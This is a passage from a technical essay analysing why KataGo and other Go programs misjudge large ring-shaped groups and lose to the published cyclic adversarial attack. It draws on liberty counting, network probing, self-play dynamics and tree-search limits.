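In a line of 20 stones with 5 liberties in total, every stone has received the counts from all the others after 19 steps. More steps change nothing, because there are no stones beyond the ends of the line. After 40 steps, every stone still has the correct total of 5.

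Now suppose the 20 stones form a ring, the outline of a six-by-six square, again with 5 liberties. In 40 steps, the count from each direction goes round the ring twice and reaches 10. The total at each stone is therefore about four times the true number: 20, or 21 if the stone has a liberty of its own.

Taking fewer steps wouldn't solve the problem, because no fixed number of steps works for both this ring and a long line. On this ring, the total can go wrong from the tenth step, when the counts from the two directions meet on the far side and both include the same stone. But a line of 40 stones needs 39 steps before the stones at its ends have the right total.

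Suppose that one stone in the ring, with no liberties of its own, changes colour. The ring becomes a line of 19 stones, the counts stop at the gap, and the total drops from about 20 to 5, which is the true number of liberties both before and after the change. If the network counts like this, its judgment should change sharply when someone breaks a ring, even if the break doesn't affect the fight.

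Wu says small rings cause no trouble, although by this arithmetic they ought to be worse than large ones. Eight stones around a single empty point form a ring, and in 40 steps a count would go round it five times. Wu's explanation is that a few layers can take in the whole shape at once. Such shapes are also extremely common, and the network has to recognise them anyway to judge whether a group has two eyes.

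Methods that pass messages between neighbours are common in other fields, where loops are a known difficulty. *Message passing methods on complex networks* (2022) explains that these methods are exact on networks without loops and usually work well when all the loops are long. Short loops cause the trouble, whereas in Wu's account long ones do. The likely reason is that many of these methods pass on probabilities, whose influence fades over a long loop, while a running total doesn't fade. The remedy for short loops is close to Wu's account of eyes. It treats each point and all the short loops through it as a single neighbourhood, which makes the calculation exact again if there are no loops longer than these. For a large ring in Go, the neighbourhood would have to be as big as the ring.

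### Two ideas of a liberty

When the same discussion turned to whether learning systems naturally arrive at the concepts people use, Wu described two ways the network might have learned to count a group's liberties. The correct way is to count the different empty points next to the group. The other is to start from a single stone, add up the empty points beside it, then do the same for each neighbouring stone of its colour, and so on without turning back. This method subtracts something when the group touches the same empty point from several sides.

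The first idea is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute because it needs no memory of which stones it has already counted. Programmers often make the same mistake when they write code to explore a graph and forget to record which nodes it has visited. The code works until it meets a loop. Large rings are so rare in self-play that the two ideas rarely give different results in KataGo's training games.

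A network could avoid counting liberties twice by passing on a list of them instead of a number, since adding a point that is already on the list changes nothing. But a full list would need 361 yes-or-no values at every stone, and each layer of the 2022 network has only 256 values per point for everything it computes. Methods that use fewer values may well exist, especially as an exact count seldom matters once a group has plenty of liberties, but they would probably still take up more of the network than a running total does.

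Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was right in outline, even if some details were wrong or other effects also played a part. He said he was proposing the second idea of a liberty "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

### Liberties or eyes

The network may be miscounting eyes as well as liberties. Wu argues for this in the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero's network, and recommends that researchers look at eyes first.

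Strong players usually care about how many moves the opponent needs to capture a group, rather than its literal number of liberties. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them inside an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move. The capture then takes three moves, not two. Wu expects a network to learn something closer to this practical count, which is hard to define exactly and can differ from one fight to another.

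It is also unclear how an inflated liberty count would affect the network's evaluation. A surrounded group with no eyes will die however many liberties it has if every group around it is permanently alive. The effect of eyes is simpler, because two eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it. If a ring has one eye and the network counts that eye once from each direction around the ring, it would treat the group as having two eyes and so as completely safe. This would explain the victim's confidence better than extra liberties would. Wu reports that the same misjudgment seems to occur with eyes in his experiments with the networks' outputs.

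KataGo's inputs provide another reason to consider miscounted eyes as an explanation. Wu's hand-coded input maps give the network the liberty count of any group with three or fewer. A ring that the adversary can capture on its next move has one liberty, and since each enemy stone fills at most one, the ring normally had two or three a few moves earlier. Yet the victim often remains confident until just before the capture, when its inputs already include the correct count. An inflated liberty count therefore can't be the whole explanation at that point. A miscounted eye still could be, because a group whose only liberties are two separate one-point eyes has exactly two liberties and is safe.

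Leela Zero's network also misjudges cyclic groups, though its only inputs are the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. The hand-coded maps therefore neither cause the error nor prevent it.

### Breaking the ring

The best evidence that the ring itself matters comes from editing positions. Wu compared three kinds of position. In the first, a group surrounds some enemy stones and links back to itself. In the other two, a group surrounds enemy stones in much the same way but doesn't link back to itself. Across many positions, KataGo misjudged the first kind but not the other two. It made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside it or between it and the stones inside.

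A commenter doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that the same fact supports the explanation. If KataGo handles inside liberties well except when there is a large ring, the ring is the likely cause. The comparison also weakens another suggestion from the discussion, that KataGo's real mistake is to think the small group inside the ring is dead, because cases B and C also have a surrounded group inside. However, Wu gave no figures, so it is hard to know how many positions he tried or whether there were exceptions.

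Wang and colleagues made a few pairs of boards more carefully. In each of the first three pairs below, the boards are almost identical, but only one has a complete ring.

| Pair | Where the position came from | Change between the two boards | Status of the large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Built by hand, with few moves available | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead |
| Human game | A team member's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead |
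| Adversary game | Adapted from one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by one point | Alive |
| Control | The same adversary game, with the ring already broken | The latest move goes elsewhere | No complete ring on either board |

In the constructed pair, breaking the ring doesn't affect the score, the liberties of any stone, which groups are alive or what the best moves are. In the pair from the human game, it changes the score by at most one point, which doesn't affect who is winning. But many versions of KataGo give very different evaluations of the two boards in each pair.

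This is difficult to reconcile with the objective reading, because a change that hardly affects the result should hardly affect the evaluation. The constructed position is also simple, so a hard fight can't explain the difference. The approximate-procedure reading predicts this kind of change. The pattern reading can accommodate it, since a board without a large ring looks more like KataGo's training games. But it gives no particular reason why the link that closes the ring should matter so much more than Wu's other edits, which moved liberties without opening or closing the ring.

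Two observations don't fit the simplest version of Wu's explanation. One comes from the game that Pelrine annotated, where the network misjudged a large group even though one stone was missing from the ring. A count that passed only between touching stones would stop at the gap. But Go players treat two stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them, and a useful count would have to cross gaps of that kind. If the network's count does too, Wu's explanation can still hold, but it is harder to test, because looking at which stones touch is no longer enough to tell whether the network will treat a group as a ring.

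The other is that networks misjudge large groups that don't form rings, such as most of those the adversary captured partway through its training. Counting round a loop can't explain those mistakes. In the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu also points to known positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognize that a large group is in atari. He takes them as a sign that the networks have learned "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics" that nearly always work. This is much messier than a single counting method with a single flaw, and somewhat closer to the pattern reading. The networks' method may be unreliable on large groups in general and worst on rings.

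### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also examined what happens inside KataGo when it evaluates a ring. Each layer of the 2022 network produces 256 maps of the board, called channels. Each channel has a number, called an activation, at every point on the board. The researchers recorded the activations at the first layer, at each of the 40 blocks after it and at the end of the main network. They ran the network without search throughout.

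They first compared the 2022 KataGo network with eight other versions on the same position, the complete ring from the human game. Four of these versions were earlier and four were later, spaced roughly evenly through training. Only the last two had trained on cyclic positions, so the other six showed how much the activations change during ordinary training.

Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, which makes differences in the later layers look bigger. To correct for this, the researchers divided the largest difference from the 2022 network at each layer by that network's largest activation there. All the versions were similar up to about layer 11. The newest then began to diverge, clearly from about layer 16 and especially from layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the differences over each channel, both versions trained on rings separated from the rest after layer 21.

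The researchers concluded that KataGo probably misjudges the ring in its later layers, perhaps around layer 21. The evidence is indirect, because training might correct the final judgment by changing layers after the one where the mistake begins. The result fits Wu's explanation, since an error that builds up as counts go round a ring should appear fairly late, but it would fit any other mistake equally well if the network determines late which groups are alive.

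Individual channels gave a clearer result. At layer 26, two channels, M4 and K15, differed across the entire board between the 2022 network and the newest version. The same two channels stood out when the 2022 network alone was run on the complete ring and on the broken one, in both the human game and the constructed position. Training on rings and breaking the ring therefore had a similar effect on the same part of the network.

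In the pair where the large group was alive, the difference in these channels was fainter. The researchers suggest that this is because the group was safe anyway, so the ring made less difference to how safe it looked. Another possible reason is that the ring on the pair's second board was open but could still be completed, and the network seems to treat some nearly complete rings as complete.

Changing any stone will change some activations, but the two channels showed nothing unusual in the control pair. This shows that moving a stone in a similar position isn't enough to produce the effect, though a single control can't rule out every other cause.

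It isn't clear what the two channels represent. They change over the whole board, whereas a count of liberties or eyes should appear mainly on the stones of the ring. The sign of their activations also depends on whose turn it is. Both facts would fit a signal for which player is winning, in which case the channels would reflect the mistake without causing it. The researchers also warn that the versions of KataGo begin to diverge before layer 26, so the mistake may not originate in these channels.

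### The missing experiment

All of this evidence from inside the network is correlational. To find the cause, researchers would have to change the network's activations and see how its evaluation changes. They could, for example, run KataGo on a complete ring but replace the values in a few channels with those from the broken ring. If KataGo then evaluated the group as dead, those channels would contribute to the error. By repeating this at earlier layers, they could trace the error back towards its source. To confirm Wu's explanation, they would also have to find channels that hold a count and show that the count keeps rising as it goes round the ring.

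*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* shows that such experiments can work on a Go network. The researchers studied how Leela Zero judges ladders and found a very small set of components that cause its judgment. One channel mattered far more than the others, and it appeared almost as early in the network as information could spread across the board. They chose Leela Zero over KataGo partly because KataGo's hand-coded inputs already include the answer for ladders. They left open whether a mechanism for counting liberties could explain the cyclic attack. In the discussion with Wu, someone who had worked on Leela Zero's network said that a separate group had studied a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far. No published study appears to have isolated a counting mechanism in KataGo since then.

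A later experiment supports the part of Wu's explanation that concerns convolutions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024; a different Wu) compared a purely convolutional network with one that also had transformer layers, which let distant points exchange information directly. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. The test was to predict who would end up owning the stones in rings from the adversary's games. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that predicted the wrong owner with full confidence for every stone would score 4, and one that always gave both players even odds would score 1.

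The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong, as KataGo is about rings, and its error was much worse than if it had been unsure. It had learned from human games, so neither self-play nor imitating a search is necessary for the error. The mixed network did considerably better, as one would expect if passing information from neighbour to neighbour were part of the problem. But that can't be the whole problem, because *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that a program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network also loses to cyclic attacks.

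## Why did self-play not correct the error?

By 2022, KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself. Any losses from leaving a ring undefended should have lowered the value head's estimates for similar positions. But the same network plays both sides, so if it misses the danger to its own ring, it will usually also miss the chance to capture its opponent's. Large rings are also very rare, so few results depend on them.

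### Winning against oneself

The value head doesn't learn who would win with best play. The paper that introduced AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, defines two different quantities. Let $p$ be the program's way of choosing moves and $s_a$ the position after move $a$. If both quantities give the chance of winning, from 0 to 1, for the player to move, one can write them like this:

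$$v^{p}(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\bigl(1-v^{p}(s_a)\bigr)\qquad\qquad v^{*}(s)=\max_a\,\bigl(1-v^{*}(s_a)\bigr)$$

In a finished game, $v^p$ and $v^*$ both equal the actual result. At earlier positions, $v^p$ averages over the possible moves, weighted by how often the program plays them, while $v^*$ always takes the best move. So $v^p$ is the chance of winning when the program plays both sides, and $v^*$ is the result when both sides play perfectly. The two agree if the program never misses a winning move, but can differ if it does.

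AlphaGo's developers wrote that they would ideally know $v^*$, but in practice they estimated $v^p$ for their strongest policy. The later programs do the same. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes AlphaZero's value output as an estimate of the result under its current policy.

Suppose Black has a large group whose fate decides the game, and White can capture it with correct play. With best play, Black's chance of winning is 0. In self-play, though, White finds the capture in only one game out of ten. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Black's labels average 0.9. With KataGo's logarithmic loss, a head that always gives Black a chance of $q$ has an average loss (leaving out the constant weight) of

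$$-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q)$$

The average loss is smallest at $q=0.9$, where it equals 0.33. The remaining loss comes from results varying between games. An output of 0.01 would be nearly right about best play, but its average loss would be 4.15, and training would push it back up towards 0.9. Minimising AlphaZero's squared error gives the same answer. Once the value head outputs 0.9, training has no error left to correct, even though the group is dead. A network could therefore learn its training target perfectly and still be badly wrong about the result against an opponent who finds the capture every time.

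Self-play normally gets out of this situation because the program's play changes. Suppose White nearly always completes the capture once it has made the first move. The value head can learn from those games that the position after that move is good for White. The next search then gives the move more playouts, the policy head learns to play it more often, and White's success rate might rise from one in ten to five in ten. Black's labels then average 0.5, and the value head's estimate falls to match.

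Trudeau and Bowling point out that this only works if the value estimates used in the search are accurate enough. If the value head gives Black 0.9 both before and after White's first move, the search won't favour that move, and the success rate will stay the same.

The victim's estimates in games against the adversary are usually above 99%, even higher than in this example. If that were an accurate average of KataGo's own results in self-play, its opponent would have found the capture in fewer than one game in a hundred. It seems more likely that the network had seen too few large rings to learn that average and rated them like other large groups.

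Once a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games started from positions with rings, Wu saw many of its predictions for such positions change dramatically within two months. KataGo was still playing both sides, so it presumably captured rings often enough in those games to contradict its own estimates. For those positions at least, the lack of examples seems to have mattered more than the blind spot shared by both sides.

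### Fewer than one game in a thousand

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason arise naturally in under 0.1% of games. He says a notable case occurs in top professional play only once every few years, and Go commentators usually report on it.

KataGo trains on a moving window of recent positions. At the end of its 2019 run, the window held about 22 million positions, which would have come from roughly 380,000 games. Wu estimates that fewer than 400 of those games contained such a ring. If the opponent found the capture one time in ten, the network saw a ring captured in fewer than 40 games. KataGo's ownership labels still record who ended up with the ring, even when something else on the board decided the game.

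Such a rare error adds almost nothing to the average loss. Suppose that one game in 10,000 is decided by a ring of stones, and the value head gives the eventual winner a 1% chance. The loss for that game is 4.6, but averaged over all 10,000 games, it adds less than 0.0005. Wu thinks this is too little for training to replace the simple count with a correct one.

KataGo's training includes some unusual positions. On a full-size board, the program samples an average of about 14 opening moves in each game directly from the policy head. It gives Black extra stones in 5% of games, and in another 5% it branches into an odd opening after about nine turns. These variations all occur early in the game, whereas the adversary often needs more than a hundred moves to surround a ring.

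KataGo also tries an alternative move at 2.5% of positions, at any stage of the game. But the value label for the new position is the search's estimate of the winning chances, so the label repeats any error in the program's existing evaluation.

Rarity and the shared blind spot reinforce each other. The program seldom attacks a ring, so most of the few games that contain one end with the ring intact. Those results support the mistaken estimate that the ring is safe, and that estimate steers the search away from the capture.

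A time-saving rule that Wu describes probably makes this worse. Once the search has given one side less than a 5% chance of winning for five turns in a row, KataGo searches less and records fewer positions for training. It keeps only 28% of the positions it would otherwise record when the estimate is 1%, and only 10% as the estimate approaches zero. This saves computation when the game is over, but when the estimate is wrong because of a ring, it discards most of the positions that could correct it. KataGo still plays the game to the end and records the true result. In AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, the losing side can resign, and if it does so because it misjudges a ring, the game is recorded as a loss and the network is trained on that result.

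### Does self-play lead to unbeatable play?

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player at equilibrium can count on at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. One might therefore expect self-play to produce a program that nobody can exploit, especially since the opponent improves whenever the program does.

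In fictitious play, the classic idealised form of self-play, each player repeatedly finds an exact best reply to the mixture of everything the opponent has played so far. KataGo trains much more crudely, making small improvements against the latest version of itself, and only in positions that this version reaches.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, analyse what can go wrong when the only opponent is the latest version. They call a game transitive if every player $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the expected result between two players depends only on the difference:

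$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

In a transitive game, each program has a rating, and the higher-rated program tends to beat the lower-rated one. If each new version beats the last, it therefore tends to beat all the earlier ones too. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. If paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper and rock replaces scissors, each new version beats the last but none is better overall. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part made of such loops. How much this affects self-play in Go depends on how large the cyclic part is among strong players.

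KataGo's 2019 run relied on playing strength being transitive. A new network replaced the current one if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it, a test that can't detect a weakness the two networks share. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems worse than the others may be part of a cycle of wins that nobody has observed yet. For example, the adversary's poor record against people doesn't indicate that it beats KataGo.

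Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, were more optimistic about games such as Go, because they expected loops to be rare among strong players. A plot with skill as height and the amount of looping as width looks like a spinning top, widest among mediocre players.

They also proved that Go contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, each strategy first identifies itself by the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board, and a table then determines which of the two players loses. These strategies play terribly, so the proof doesn't show whether strong players form such loops.

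The evidence for the narrow top of the shape is much weaker. For Go, it comes from a 3-by-3 board and from players the researchers made by varying the settings of standard search programs. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in game records from two online chess servers. But people on a chess server mostly try to do well against whoever they meet, so their games show little about what a player could do after training only to beat one particular opponent.

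The cyclic attack is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the spinning-top model, in which players fall into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so all three would have to be in the same layer. That layer would include both beginners and superhuman programs, which would make it useless as a measure of skill.

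A looser version requires only that players in a higher cluster do better as a group, and the attack doesn't refute that. Loops may also become rare only when play is much closer to perfect than KataGo's. But at KataGo's level, a program evidently can't rely on transitivity for protection.

### An opponent with the same habits

Tseng and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration and can trap the program in a local equilibrium, a way of playing that no small change improves as long as the opponent has the same habits.

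For example, suppose that capturing a ring takes a first move and four exact follow-ups, and that the program finds each follow-up half the time. Only one attempt in 16 succeeds. If the first move also gives up points elsewhere, playing it more often will probably make the program's results worse. Defending the ring barely improves them, because 15 attacks out of 16 fail anyway. To do better, the program would have to change several parts of its play at once, and training changes them gradually. Defending would improve its results immediately against an opponent who already knew the whole sequence.

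In the online discussion with Wu, the researchers who developed the attack asked whether self-play or convolutional networks were to blame. They said that some specialists in multi-agent learning consider it a standard result that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable programs. One commenter replied that both could be at fault. Suppose a convolutional network can't learn to recognise rings in general. If an adversary builds them in the top left corner, the network learns to treat rings there as dangerous. The adversary then wins with rings in the top right, the network learns about that corner and forgets the first, and the cycle continues around the board indefinitely. The commenter argued that the network can't avoid rings altogether, because nobody can win at Go that way.

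The forgetting in this account doesn't match what happened when Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a series of adversaries, because the retrained networks kept beating the earlier adversaries and lost to new ones. The more general point, that a poor network design and a narrow choice of opponents can make each other worse, still seems right. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games made the same error without any self-play, but large, unsettled rings hardly ever occur in either human games or self-play.

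### Populations, regularisation and different starting points

A program could instead train against a population of opponents. AlphaGo did this in a limited way in 2016, when its policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to avoid overfitting to the current version. That guards against forgetting, but all the earlier versions may share the same blind spot.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that keeps a set of programs, computes an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new program to beat that mixture and adds it to the set. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that ordinary self-play lacks PSRO's guarantee of approaching an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues found that PSRO greatly outperformed self-play in two games about dividing limited resources, and that a variant which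 encourages each program to build on its strengths did better still. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, also trained against opponents meant to exploit its weaknesses.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the idea directly against adversaries. Victims trained with a population of opponents took longer to exploit, and larger populations helped more. But the experiments used two simple environments, not Go. *A-PSRO* (2023) includes a simplified small-board version of Go, but only as one of several test games for a method that works on tables of results between strategies.

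Nobody appears to have trained a full-strength Go program with PSRO, and the computation required is an obvious obstacle. The original cyclic adversary took about 14% as much computation to train as KataGo, so eight members that each needed that much would together take more than KataGo itself.

Regularised methods limit how far a program's play can move from a reference strategy at each stage, which stops it from cycling between strategies as it adapts to its own latest version. DeepNash used this approach to master Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Wang and colleagues suggested it for Go in 2023, and in 2025 Tseng and colleagues still listed both DeepNash and PSRO as ideas to try. Population methods such as PSRO seem to suit this weakness better. There is no sign that KataGo kept learning about rings and then forgetting them. Instead, it rarely encountered them, and an opponent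 that looks for weaknesses would create them.

Starting self-play from different positions takes less computation. Trudeau and Bowling's program, Go-Exploit, does this by starting many of its games from an archive of positions that came up in earlier games or searches. In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, it learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero did. But the archive holds only positions that the program has already reached or considered, and the program starts most often from the common ones.

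Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose the starting positions by how wrong the program was. For a game of $T$ moves with result $z$, they define the regret of the position at move $t$ as

$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i)-z\bigr)^2$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it chose at move $i$. The program restarts most often from positions with high regret. With 40 further rounds of training, this raised a strong 9-by-9 program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while neither ordinary AlphaZero training nor Go-Exploit brought any improvement.

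In the dead-group example, this method would pick out the right game. If the search's estimate for Black stays at 0.9, the regret is about 0.01 in each of the nine games that Black wins and about 0.81 in the one where White finds the capture. Training would return to the capture much more often than it occurs in self-play. But if neither side ever finds the capture, every result agrees with the mistaken estimate and the regret stays low. The experiment also couldn't show whether the method helps with rings, because the original cyclic adversary needed a bigger board to win.

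## Why does tree search only partly make up for it?

KataGo combines its network's evaluations with search, so a network error about rings doesn't necessarily lose the game. The search follows the real rules of Go. Once a line of play captures a ring, the network evaluates a position with no ring in it, which it usually does accurately. A line that reaches the capture therefore returns roughly the right value, and the search averages it into the value of every move that led there.

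A search of several thousand positions can miss the capture, even though the capture is often fewer than ten moves away when the victim makes its fatal mistake. The search uses the policy head to decide which moves to try first and the value head for nearly all the numbers it averages, and both heads are unreliable about rings.

### How long an unlikely move has to wait

The victim's search has to find the moves that close the adversary's trap to detect the danger. KataGo rarely attacks such rings in its own games, so its policy head may give those moves very low probabilities.

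Suppose the search has reached a position where its favoured move has an average value of 0.99. It assumes that an untried move is worth 0.80, the policy head gives that move a probability of 0.0001, and the constant in the PUCT rule is 1. After $N$ visits to this position, nearly all of them to the favoured move, that move's own bonus is negligible. The search tries the other move once

$$0.80+0.0001\sqrt{N}>0.99$$

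This requires $\sqrt{N}$ to exceed 1,900, so the search first tries the move after about 3.6 million visits. The moves' values matter only through their gap of 0.19, so the result is the same on the adversary's turns, when every move looks nearly hopeless. In general, the search first tries a move after about $(g/cP)^2$ visits, where $g$ is the gap, $P$ is the move's policy probability and $c$ is a constant. A move that is ten times less likely therefore needs a hundred times as many visits.

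| Policy probability | Visits before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 361 |
| 0.001 | 36,100 |
| 0.0001 | 3.6 million |
| 0.00001 | 361 million |

With the settings Wu published for KataGo, a probability of 0.0001 corresponds to 3.3 million visits to a single position. If that position is a few moves down the tree and receives one in a hundred of the search's visits, the whole search needs a hundred times as many.

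Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, describe this dependence on the policy head more generally. They show that the proportions in which the search visits the moves approximate the distribution $\mathbf{y}$ that maximises

$$\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y}-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_\theta,\mathbf{y})$$

$\mathbf{q}$ holds the average values of the moves, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}_\theta$ holds the policy head's probabilities. The KL term measures how far $\mathbf{y}$ departs from those probabilities, and $\lambda_N$ sets how much the departure counts. The search therefore balances favoring the moves with the best values against staying close to the policy head's probabilities. Since $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, cutting the weight of those probabilities to a tenth takes a hundred times as many visits. With enough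 visits, $\mathbf{y}$ depends almost entirely on the values, which helps only if the values are right.

### The trap looks harmless until it closes

Even if the search tries the adversary's first attacking move, the ring is still on the board, so the value head still gives the victim about a 99% chance of winning. That evaluation doesn't lead the search to explore this line more than any other. Wu noticed a related problem in KataGo's training, where a good move could get a poor first evaluation and then not be explored further. KataGo's remedy is to require a minimum number of playouts for each move it has tried, but this applies only to moves from the current position, so it doesn't help the search find a capture several moves later.

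Each additional move that the search has to find multiplies the number of visits needed. Suppose the adversary needs several exact moves, the policy head gives each a probability of 1%, and the value head's estimate doesn't change until the capture. By the formula above, the search tries the first attacking move after 361 visits. Because the moves' values are equal, visits then settle roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities, so the attacking move gets about 1% of them. The next position also needs 361 visits before the search tries the second attacking move, which requires about 36,100 visits to the position where the attack began. The third attacking move takes 3.6 million, the fourth 361 million and the fifth 36 billion. This illustration leaves out the victim's moves in between, but it shows how a search could miss a capture even if the network gave every attacking move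 a probability of 1%.

The victim's own moves also make the search harder. It can play almost anywhere on the board while its ring is in danger, and most of those moves lose in the same way. A refutation in one branch of the tree doesn't carry over to the others, so the search has to find the capture again after each move. When one careless move starts to look bad, the search turns to another it hasn't refuted yet. Wang and colleagues note that many positions also offer moves that only delay the capture, typically threats the opponent has to answer. Each such exchange pushes the capture two moves deeper.

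A move's average value also falls slowly after the search has found the capture. If a careless move has averaged 0.99 over a million visits and every later visit returns 0, the average needs another 980,000 visits to fall to 0.5. The search will normally switch to another move long before that, but that move may be just as careless.

### Chess traps in a game of Go

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman described this weakness of tree search in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), years before KataGo. They studied UCT, an older relative of KataGo's search that needs no neural network and can judge positions by playing random games from them. They defined a level-$k$ search trap as a position, reached by one bad move, from which the opponent can force a win in $k$ moves.

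Such traps were common in chess. About 12% of positions taken 47 turns into grandmaster games had one within reach at level 5 or below. UCT could recognise traps at level 3 but was likely to miss those at level 5 and above. In one position with a level-5 trap, it rated the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. The researchers then started the search inside the trap, so that every visit went there, and let it examine ten times as many positions as a systematic search would need, but its estimate stayed above −0.15.

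UCT failed even though it searched deeply enough. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than level 5, because it followed promising lines far ahead instead of checking all the short ones.

Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps were unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board rather than on one piece such as the king. That seems right for ordinary games, but the adversary makes the result depend on one enormous group, whose capture decides the game much as checkmate does. Positions like this are what make chess hard for this kind of search. KataGo's network normally compensates by recognising familiar traps without searching them. It can't do this around rings, so KataGo has to rely on the search, with its limits.

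In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman also built artificial game trees with winning plans hidden at known depths. The time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves. One reason is that the losing side keeps switching to moves the search hasn't refuted. Even with only two moves per turn, the search may have to check $2^{d/2}$ separate lines to confirm a plan of depth $d$.

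One experiment closely resembles the situation of a player whose ring is in danger. The player has a simple winning plan, but a different first move looks better on average despite leading into a trap. When early samples favored the wrong move, the tree search algorithm UCT needed about 148 iterations to settle on the winning plan if the opponent's refutation was shallow, and about 3,800 if it was deep. The winning plan itself was shallow in both cases. A simple saving move can therefore take a long search to choose, because most of the search goes into showing that the alternatives lose. This may be why KataGo misses defensive moves that a person finds obvious.

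Theory allows for much worse. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed the search that AlphaZero uses on a chain of decisions. The player can stop at any step and collect a reward. Each further step lowers the reward for stopping, until the very last step pays the most. If $m_d$ is the number of visits to the position after $d$ steps, then by the time the search first reaches the end of a chain of $D$ steps,

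$$m_{d-1}\ge\left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2$$

where $c$ is a constant that sets the size of the exploration bonus. Each extra step therefore roughly squares the number of visits required. With 20 steps and $c=2$ the total exceeds $10^{200}$, although the whole tree has only about two million positions. The policy head isn't to blame here, because the proof gives both moves equal probability. But the bound doesn't apply to a search that avoids returning to finished lines, and the researchers use the example precisely because it is so misleading. Rings are less extreme, since the estimates on the way to the capture stay roughly level instead of getting worse at every step.

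### Up to ten million visits

Against the original cyclic adversary, search helps slowly. Wang and colleagues ran the adversary with 600 visits a move against the unpatched 2022 network.

| Victim's visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates are imprecise because each comes from 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%, so chance alone could explain the difference between them, but it can't plausibly explain the fall from 97.3%.

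The adversary's 97.3% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, and its 72% win rate to a lead of about 160. The victim therefore gained about 460 points from a little over eleven doublings of its visits, or roughly 40 per doubling. In ordinary play, the same network gained nearly 200 points per doubling between 1 and 512 visits. The comparison is rough because the ranges of visits differ, but extra search seems to help far less against this adversary than against a normal opponent.

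Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many when it beat professionals. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran 1,024 search threads in parallel. This tends to weaken play for a given number of visits, so the victim would have been somewhat stronger with a single thread. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight of these games. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5, margins as lopsided as those at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that the win rates of some later attacks on hardened networks drop sharply as the victim searches more.

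### Does more search mean better judgment?

The adversary's win rate could fall as the victim searches more even if the victim judges rings no better. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary predicts the victim's replies from its policy head alone, and those predictions get worse the more the victim searches. The adversary also trained against victims with at most 131,072 visits, so a victim with a million is an unfamiliar opponent. A victim that searches more might also form fewer rings for reasons unrelated to the danger.

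The adversary lost some games because it predicted the victim's moves poorly. An older version, whose training had stopped at victims with 256 visits, won all its games when it simulated the victim's full search. But when it modelled only the victim's policy head, its win rate fell as the victim's visits rose.

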